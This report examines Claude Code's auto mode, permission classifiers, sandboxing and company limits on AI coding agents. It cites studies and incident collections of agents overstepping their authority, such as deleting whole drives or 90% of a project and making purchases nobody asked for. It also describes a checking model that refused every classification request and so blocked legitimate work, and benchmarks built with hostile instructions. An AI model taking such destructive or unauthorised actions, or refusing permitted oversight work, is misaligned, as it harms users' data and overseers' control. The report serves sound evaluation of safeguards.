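Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

Since version 2.1.283, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including for companies that use Claude through another cloud provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode but can switch. Administrators can choose another default or turn auto mode off.

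Some companies' developers will therefore still get manual approval even though no one chose it. An Enterprise customer that holds back updates may have a version from before the change, and sessions with older models also start in manual mode, so two developers with the same plan could see very different numbers of prompts.

Claude Code now starts in the same mode by default in the terminal and in VS Code, so the default alone shouldn't make the editor slower. A project's settings can still create a difference. For example, they can make terminal sessions start in plan mode, but the VS Code extension ignores that setting.

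### Automatic approval on ambiguous operations tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for operations work, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request has a clear goal but leaves some doubt about which items the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable.

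Of the 253 actions that would change something, 160 reached the classifier. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own data. It also let through most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The two false-alarm rates are compatible because they come from very different workloads. Anthropic sampled its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues chose requests that leave unclear what the agent is allowed to do. A web developer who edits pages and runs tests should expect a rate closer to Anthropic's. An operations engineer who often writes "clean up the old jobs" could see many more blocks.

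In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of Claude Code and with the automatic approval modes of Codex and Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They added banking and Slack tasks that contained hostile instructions, to see whether the products also blocked legitimate actions in those tasks.

| Product | Authorised operations actions blocked | Authorised banking and Slack actions blocked |
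|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 37% (19 of 52) | 12% |
| Codex | 10% (12 of 116) | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 31% (15 of 49) | 13% |

On the operations tasks, none of the three products blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The rates can't be used to rank the products fairly, because each product checked only the actions its own agent proposed.

Much of the problem was that the requests didn't specify what was permitted. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, a limit the classifier can't infer from the request. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and project, then resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's false blocks fell from 42% to 2% and Qwen Code's from 29% to 2%. Codex's fell from 10% to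 3%, which could be due to chance. All three also approved far fewer unauthorised actions.

The sentence helped the agents as well as the classifiers. When the agents repeated the full tasks with it, the share in which Claude Code reached the correct final result rose from 25% to 94%. Codex rose from 34% to 99% and Qwen Code from 21% to 49%. None of the agents proposed an unauthorised action. A developer whose operations request keeps getting blocked may therefore get further by stating the request's limits than by switching products.

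Instructions written by a company would probably help less than those in the study. The researchers took theirs from the benchmark's answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A company would have to work out and maintain its own rules, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken ones.

In one case, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier in Claude Code's checks raised false blocks on the banking and Slack tasks from 23 to 134 out of 224. The increase occurred because Opus refused all 197 requests to reason about a flagged action, and Claude Code treats a missing decision as a block. A developer would see a denied action, although the cause was the checking model's refusal. The researchers had to set up this combination themselves, so it doesn't reflect what ordinary users get.

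### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide once, in advance, which kinds of action to allow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

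One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, while those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6%. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers also blocked less than the group with model review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

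The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left those decisions to permission prompts. Participants then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that the prompts showed them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan didn't ask for reasons. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but their total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter.

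Developers may write better rules than these participants did, because a rule about one test command is much narrower than a rule about spending money, and its effects are easier to predict. But the result is a warning for any company that plans to let its staff write their own permission policies. If most of the rules are set to "ask", the company will still depend on people paying attention to each request.

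People who reviewed every action in this study stopped 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the prompts may explain some of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, each with a plain description of what would happen and who or what it would affect. Coding agents often show a long shell command and leave the user to work out its effects.

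### Damage to files and the case for restriction

Removing permission prompts without replacing them can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

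Some agents deleted entire drives or home folders. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, the damage was permanent in 40% of cases. Harm spread beyond the project in 42% of the incidents and attacks. This supports employers limiting an agent to certain folders, even if the project itself is backed up.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the permission prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request, and a few involved both problems. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

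Even a careful user can make a mistake when a prompt is uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can do anything the user's account can do, and the user would have to read it to judge the request. An employer that forces a prompt for every command may therefore slow developers down without giving them enough information to prevent harm.

These counts don't show how likely damage is in either mode. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts and caused no trouble, and people are more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a small one. Almost all the reports also predate auto mode, so they mostly concern agents with no classifier in place of the user. They are good evidence against turning off every check, but they don't establish whether manual approval is safer than auto mode.

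### Sandboxes in place of prompts

Because a sandbox limits the damage a command can do, the harness can let commands run inside it without asking about each one. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* advises people who want fewer prompts but don't want a classifier to keep manual mode and let sandboxed commands run automatically. Rules that deny a command or require approval for a particular one still apply.

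In the date repair, this would remove the prompts for the two test runs but not for the two edits, because the sandbox covers only shell commands. In the 40-call illustration, if eight of the ten prompts were for commands, the wait would fall from 10 minutes to 2 for a quick user and from 50 minutes to 10 for a slow one.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own settings, and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. Someone would have to permit the site that hosts the date test's time-zone package, for example. Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (which runs Linux inside Windows), so a company with ordinary Windows laptops has more to set up.

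Zhong and colleagues found poorly fitting sandboxes in 41 of the reports they studied. Some blocked test suites or project builds. When a sandboxed command fails, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox, so a sandbox that is too strict can bring back the prompts it was meant to remove. Repeated offers also push users to turn the sandbox off completely. If the sandbox is too loose, the agent can still delete any project file inside it.

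Using auto mode with a sandbox can reduce some of this upkeep. When a sandboxed command needs network access, the agent lists the sites, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code allows access to those sites for that command only. An administrator then doesn't have to predict every site in advance, but the decision depends on a classifier that can make mistakes.

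Zhong and colleagues propose making changes reversible instead of asking about them beforehand. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and asks during the task only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it (99%), and users had fewer requests to answer. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, they treated the harmful changes as part of the job, but the user could still reject them at the end. That final review also takes time, but the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

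## What companies observed when they opened or restricted access

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers agents that run in the terminal. They already had GitHub Copilot in their editors, including agent mode, so the company could look at what a command-line agent added. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April. Those who took up Claude Code or Copilot CLI merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers estimate they would have otherwise. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the shared code.

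### How the researchers estimated the gain

Busy engineers were more likely to try the new agents. Those who opened at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who opened none, so a plain comparison of users with non-users would have exaggerated the gain. The researchers instead predicted what the adopters would have merged without an agent:

1. They selected engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.
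2. They took a sample of engineers who met the same minimum but never used either agent, divided them at random into ten groups, and calculated each group's daily average of merged pull requests.
3. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of data from before the rollout, to find how the adopters' average rose and fell with the averages of the ten groups.
4. They used the ten groups' figures for the next 115 days to predict the adopters' average, and compared the prediction with what the adopters actually merged.

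If the model predicted 50 pull requests for a typical adopter, a 24% gain would mean the adopter merged 62. A company holiday wouldn't distort the result, because it would lower both the prediction and the real figure. But the method can't correct for something that affects only the adopters. For example, if many of them were working on a product due to ship in the spring, they would have merged more anyway.

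The researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up rollout date, 6 October 2025, to check for false gains. The table shows this placebo check alongside the main results.

| Period | Difference from prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period after the rollout | +24.0% | +14.5% to +33.7% |
| February only | +29.4% | +17.7% to +44.4% |
| March and April | +20.0% | +7.4% to +35.9% |
| Placebo rollout in October | −1.1% | −10.6% to +8.6% |

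The placebo result is reassuring, though its interval includes a false gain of up to 8.6%. The check also can't detect the effect of anything else that began in January along with the agents, such as a new project. Adoption clustered among colleagues. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used Copilot CLI, the odds that another engineer would try it were more than three times as high as when none had. A team may therefore have taken up the agent just as it started a busy project.

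There is no clear sign that the gain is fading. The estimate for March and April is about nine points lower than for February, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance, though a real decline is also possible. The gain is unlikely to have disappeared completely, since the whole interval for March and April is above zero.

### Comparing each engineer's own weeks

A second analysis avoided comparing adopters with other people. It compared weeks in which an engineer used an agent with weeks in which the same engineer didn't, using this model:

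log(expected pull requests) = the engineer's usual level + the company-wide level that week + the effect of the number of days of agent use

Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one. In weeks with five or more days of use, they merged 50.1% more.

These figures probably overstate the effect, because the model accounts for company-wide holidays but not for one person's leave. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request and opens the agent every working day, and the agent makes no difference. In a full week, the engineer merges five pull requests and uses the agent on five days. In a week with two days of leave, both numbers fall to three. The analysis would then find that heavier use goes with more pull requests, although the cause is the number of days at work.

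Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result as an association, mainly because engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks when they used the agents most. They point to an earlier Copilot study that found gains even after controlling for effort. The 24.0% figure is still the better estimate of the agents' effect, because one person's leave matters much less in an average over many people and several months.

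### What the gain shows about editors and terminals

The 24% measures the benefit of an additional tool, because the adopters gained a command-line agent and kept Copilot in their editors. The study didn't compare a group using a model in VS Code with a group using the same model in a terminal, so it doesn't show whether a terminal agent is better than an editor assistant.

It also isn't clear how the adopters had been using their editors. An engineer who had only used inline completion and chat would have been trying an agent for the first time, and might have gained just as much from agent mode in VS Code. The 24% gain is well within the range found by earlier studies, mostly of editor tools, that Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite. Those studies found increases in merged pull requests from a few percent to over 60%.

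The engineers' choices give little support to the idea that the terminal agent was far superior. Those who had used Copilot in their editors on at least 60 days in the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who hadn't used it there at all. But once they had tried the CLI, editor users had 12% to 15% lower odds of using it regularly, which the researchers defined as at least 5 of the first 14 days. The researchers think this is probably because these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to.

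If the editor assistant had been much weaker for their work, its heaviest users should have been the most likely to stay in the terminal. This evidence is limited because a day of editor use could mean accepting a single inline suggestion, so some of these engineers may never have compared the two as agents.

The study compared two command-line agents among engineers who had used only one of them. Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it (95% interval 23.0 to 26.8), and Claude Code users merged 11.4% more in weeks when they used it (9.4 to 13.6). The difference is surprising because developers outside Microsoft generally prefer Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two agents for different kinds of work, or that Microsoft had adapted Copilot CLI to its own way of working.

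A simpler explanation for Copilot CLI's larger gain is that the measure records only whether an engineer used the agent at all that week. If people typically used Copilot CLI on four days and Claude Code on two, Copilot CLI would show a larger gain even if a day's use of either had the same effect. The two groups also did different jobs. Microsoft had given Claude Code to particular divisions and individuals, while Copilot CLI was open to engineers generally.

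The comparison didn't hold the model constant either. Copilot can run Claude models, and the researchers mostly used Claude Opus in Copilot to draft their paper and write the analysis code. Some engineers in the two groups may therefore have used the same model. In controlled tests, Liu and Han found almost no average difference between mature harnesses on code repair, so the twofold gap at Microsoft more likely comes from the engineers and their work than from the software.

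### Who adopted the agents, and what they merged

The 24% gain applies to active engineers who used an agent in the first week of the rollout. They were probably keener than average and may have had work that suited an agent. A company that orders everyone to use one shouldn't expect the same gain.

Groups less likely to try an agent wouldn't necessarily gain less from it, however. Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying Copilot CLI than mid-level engineers, but those who used an agent had a larger increase in pull requests. The increase was particularly large for engineers with less than a year at Microsoft, although the researchers warn that some were still learning the job and would have merged more each month anyway.

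Merged pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output. Engineers can split the same work into more pull requests, and agents make this easier. If the average pull request became 19% smaller, a 24% increase in their number would leave the total amount of code about the same (1.24 × 0.81 ≈ 1). Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors small, frequent changes and can miss drawbacks such as added complexity. They counted only pull requests in Azure DevOps, one of Microsoft's code-hosting platforms, so they undercounted the work of engineers who use other systems.

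Engineers' comments suggest how some of the gain came about. The researchers surveyed people who had attended an internal event about agents and received 609 responses. One senior developer said a coding job often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to deal with errors, and each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The developer still found the agent useful because it left time for reviews and meetings. People who attend such an event probably like agents more than most people do, so the comments can't show how common this experience was.

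All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They say that nobody explicitly pressured them but that their position may have influenced their questions and interpretation. Microsoft had a commercial interest in both main findings, that agents raise output and that its own agent was associated with more than twice the gain of a competitor's. An outside team with access to the same records could check both findings.

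### A gain that faded and a gain from fewer prompts

An earlier study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, the projects' output rose at first, but the gain had faded by the second month and disappeared by the third. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* also found a longer-term increase in code complexity, which the Microsoft study didn't measure.

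The two studies differ in too many ways besides the type of tool to support the conclusion that editor assistants bring a brief boost and terminal agents a lasting one. He and colleagues counted commits (saved sets of changes) and lines of code in open-source projects, while the Microsoft team counted merged pull requests inside one company. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also point out that Cursor in 2024 and 2025 was an older generation of tool.

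Another possible cause is a change in who was using the tool. Keen developers tend to adopt first, so a project's average gain can shrink as others join, even if no individual's gain does. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say they avoid this problem by comparing each engineer's weeks with that same engineer's other weeks. Their evidence that the gain lasted comes from the synthetic comparison instead, but that followed a fixed group of adopters, so newcomers couldn't lower the average there either.

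Anthropic gives a figure close to Microsoft's for a different change. It says people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode "ship about 25% more PRs", but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The comparison could be with users who approve actions by hand, or with the same people before they switched.

If Anthropic compared auto mode users with other users, much of the gap could come from who chooses auto mode. Developers who give agents long tasks benefit most from fewer approval prompts, and they probably also produce more pull requests. If Anthropic instead compared results before and after auto mode, the new models it released during the same months could have contributed to the gain. The Microsoft and Anthropic gains are similar in size by coincidence, and the similarity doesn't make either more certain. Microsoft's figure is for adding an agent, while Anthropic's is for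 changing how an agent gets approval.

Auto mode could still plausibly help. The senior developer at Microsoft could attend a meeting while the agent worked, which is much harder if it stops every minute for approval. Among Anthropic's customers, Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has engineers review the pull requests in the morning, and Garner Health used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose these two examples to promote the feature, so they show how companies can use it but not how much a typical company gains.

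### Microsoft's restrictions on Claude

Microsoft's researchers ended their study on 29 April because the company was about to change the conditions. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The Verge first reported the decision. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* reports that it affected the Experiences and Devices team, which is responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features at the time and was less popular inside the company.

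Microsoft's official reason was to consolidate on one tool. Unnamed sources said that saving money before the end of the financial year was also a major motive. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, interprets the decision as a sign that AI can cost more than the employees who use it, though Microsoft did not give this as a reason. None of these accounts suggests that Microsoft acted because Claude Code was associated with a smaller increase in pull requests.

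Microsoft engineers who lost access to Claude Code did not necessarily lose access to Claude models. A company spokesperson reportedly said in October that Microsoft was directing staff to GitHub Copilot but that engineers could still choose other models. An engineer could therefore have used a Claude model in Claude Code in April and in Copilot CLI in June. If that engineer found Copilot CLI weaker, the cause could be the harness or the loss of familiar commands and habits.

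The switch could provide better evidence about harnesses than the rollout did, because many engineers had to change at the same time. Microsoft could compare their output before and after the switch with that of engineers who had used Copilot CLI throughout. It would need to separate engineers who kept the same model from those who also changed models.

In June, Microsoft restricted employee use of Claude Fable 5 for a different reason, which was data retention. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps prompts sent to the model for at least 30 days, and for up to two years if its systems flag them. According to Kanchwala, in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, Microsoft blocked the model in its staff's GitHub Copilot but left them other Claude models whose provider stores no prompts.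 An engineer who used Fable 5 on a personal account that month and an older Claude model at work would have noticed a difference between the models that no change to the editor could have removed.

### Spending limits at Microsoft and Meta

Cost became a bigger issue in the autumn. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* reported in October that both companies were trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Kanchwala's article *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* summarises that report. According to the summary, Microsoft has cut its projected spending on Anthropic's technology for internal use this year by a third, from $1 billion, and the number of Meta employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to about 30,000.

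Meta did this mostly by encouraging staff to use two of its own tools, Muse Code and MetaCode, so the fall doesn't mean 30,000 people lost access. Kanchwala quotes no explanation from Meta. Cost is a reasonable inference, since it was on course to spend billions of dollars on AI tools this year. But Meta also has a commercial interest in getting its employees to use and improve a competitor to Claude Code.

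Heavy use can be extremely expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report about a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI* reports that Microsoft's cloud and AI group reduced its monthly limit per employee from $100,000 to about $10,000. BriefTea took these numbers from another news site, so they are weaker evidence than the other figures. Even the lower limit would probably affect only people who run many agents or leave them working for long periods.

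Most companies spend far less on AI than Microsoft and Meta, so the decisions at those two companies are a poor guide to why an ordinary employer restricts an agent. Kanchwala cites Ramp data showing that the median US business spent $11.95 per employee on AI in July, while the top 1% spent a median of $7,400. Smaller companies may still worry about unpredictable bills. Since June, GitHub has charged for Copilot according to the model and the number of tokens. Smith (2026) explains in *GitHub Tightens Copilot's Billing and Governance Rules Ahead of a Busy Fall* that this is much harder to forecast than the old system, which charged a fixed unit for each request. A manager who wants a predictable bill might limit expensive models or the use of agents, which would give developers a weaker assistant for reasons unrelated to security.

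### Goldman Sachs and access by job

Goldman Sachs restricted access to its coding agents by occupation. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) cites a November Bloomberg report that internal guidance had limited Claude Code and GitHub's tools to the bank's engineers. Most traders and bankers lost access, including some who had built tools to follow clients' trades and model market movements, but "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept it.

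Goldman acted after a review of productivity and risk, according to Bloomberg. Its spokesperson said only that the bank makes certain tools available to staff "to determine the best use cases". State of AI suggests that the reason was that engineers' code normally goes through review and testing, while a trader's script might not. This is plausible, especially given public reports of agents damaging files, but there is no evidence that it was the bank's reasoning.

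The decision came only three months after Goldman's chief information officer had praised tools that traders and bankers built with AI and then passed to engineers for improvement. The bank may have decided that the risk outweighed the benefit, or that the tools weren't useful enough. The reported review covered both risk and usefulness, so it's unclear which mattered more.

This restriction could explain why a trader and an engineer at Goldman disagree about what AI can do. It can't explain why an engineer there might find an editor assistant weak, because Goldman's engineers kept their agents. Employees' views of AI can also differ by location because they have access to different tools. In April, the bank removed Claude from its internal AI platform for bankers in Hong Kong because of how the bank interpreted its contract with Anthropic, while ChatGPT and Gemini remained available there.

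### Surveys of adoption and governance

Two surveys from 2026 cover a wider range of companies. The LeadDev survey covered nearly 600 people, and Kapani (2026) reports its results in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* without naming a sponsor. Black Duck, a software security company, commissioned the other survey, according to Mascellino (2026) in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*. For that survey, the research firm UserEvidence questioned 831 software engineers and DevOps professionals, who build and run the systems that release software.

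| | LeadDev | Black Duck |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in use | 78% | 63% |
| GitHub Copilot in use | 56% | 83% |
| Large gain in productivity or efficiency | 26% | 58% |

The two surveys rank the products in opposite order, so neither gives a reliable ranking for companies in general. The reported gains may differ partly because of who answered. Kapani describes LeadDev's respondents as leaders, while Black Duck's were mostly people who do the technical work and may notice time savings that don't show up in a team's results. The questions were also worded differently.

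The figures of 78% adoption and 50% daily use for Claude Code in Kapani's article measure different things, although the article presents them as a fall from one to the other. The 50% is the share of respondents who named Claude Code as the most actively used tool. Another 18% named Claude's chat or model, and 14% named Copilot. A company where everyone uses Copilot every day but uses Claude Code even more would count only towards Claude Code.

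The figures suggest that Copilot is often available without being the main tool. Assuming everyone who named a tool as their most used had also adopted it, about 64% of Claude Code adopters put it first, compared with 25% of Copilot adopters. This fits the common complaint about editor assistants but doesn't show the cause. People might prefer Claude Code because it does better work, their employer restricts Copilot more, or it suits the tasks they do most.

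Few employers can tell from their own data whether a new restriction made their developers less productive. In LeadDev's survey, 31% of organisations measured the impact of their AI tools, up from 18% a year earlier, and another 48% were still working out how to measure it.

In Black Duck's survey, 97% of respondents said their teams used AI coding assistants, but only 30% described their use as fully governed. A quarter had no defined policy on AI coding. Many developers who find an assistant weak may therefore work at companies that never decided to restrict it, although product defaults, a spending limit or ordinary network rules could still constrain it.

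Among teams with full governance, 90% reported a major efficiency gain, compared with 44% of the rest. Black Duck uses this to argue that companies should govern AI more thoroughly, which would also help Black Duck sell its products. The survey can't show that governance caused the gain. Well-run companies may be better at both writing policies and using AI, and a team that depends heavily on AI has more reason to write rules for it.

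Good governance can also include code review, records of which code came from AI and a list of approved tools, none of which weakens an agent by stopping it from running a test. The result is therefore compatible with Davidovich and colleagues' finding that agents solve fewer tasks without administrator rights, but it counts against the assumption that developers do best when their employer sets no rules.

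More pull requests can also mean more work for other people. In Black Duck's survey, 52% of teams reported friction in manual code review, 51% in security testing and 48% in reworking code that AI had written. The extra pull requests at Microsoft had been merged, so reviewers had dealt with them, but the study didn't measure how much time they spent. If reviewers can't keep up, a faster agent in either the editor or the terminal may only make the review queue longer.

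### Whether staff turn to unapproved tools

Restrictions may lead developers to use tools their employer hasn't approved. Dan Moore, a director at the software company FusionAuth, suggested this to Kapani to explain why the tools companies adopt differ from the ones engineers use most. He thinks employers should ask why engineers are going around the approved choice. This is one executive's opinion, and LeadDev's survey figures don't directly support it. An engineer can prefer Claude Code over Copilot when the company has approved both, as many respondents' companies apparently had.

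According to Anthropic, frequent permission prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto, the payroll company, towards bypassing permission checks altogether, and Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this. The case shows that an inconvenient restriction can lead people to work less safely. It doesn't show that the engineers used unapproved tools, because the control they were getting round was inside an approved one.

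The loss of access reportedly frustrated some traders at Goldman, but Bloomberg's account, as State of AI relays it, doesn't mention anyone switching to a personal tool. At Microsoft and Meta, staff moved to other products that their employers had approved.

A company could look for unapproved AI tools by comparing network records with its list of approved services, or by surveying staff anonymously. Both methods would probably undercount, because network records would miss personal laptops and phones, and staff might not admit to breaking a rule even anonymously. In Black Duck's survey, a quarter of teams had no AI policy, and on those teams it may be unclear which tools are unapproved.

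Unapproved use would also distort comparisons between editor assistants and terminal agents. A developer who runs a personal agent at home has probably chosen the model, accepted the cost and kept administrator rights, and the employer's managed settings don't apply to it. Any of these differences could explain why that agent finishes a job that the company's editor assistant couldn't.
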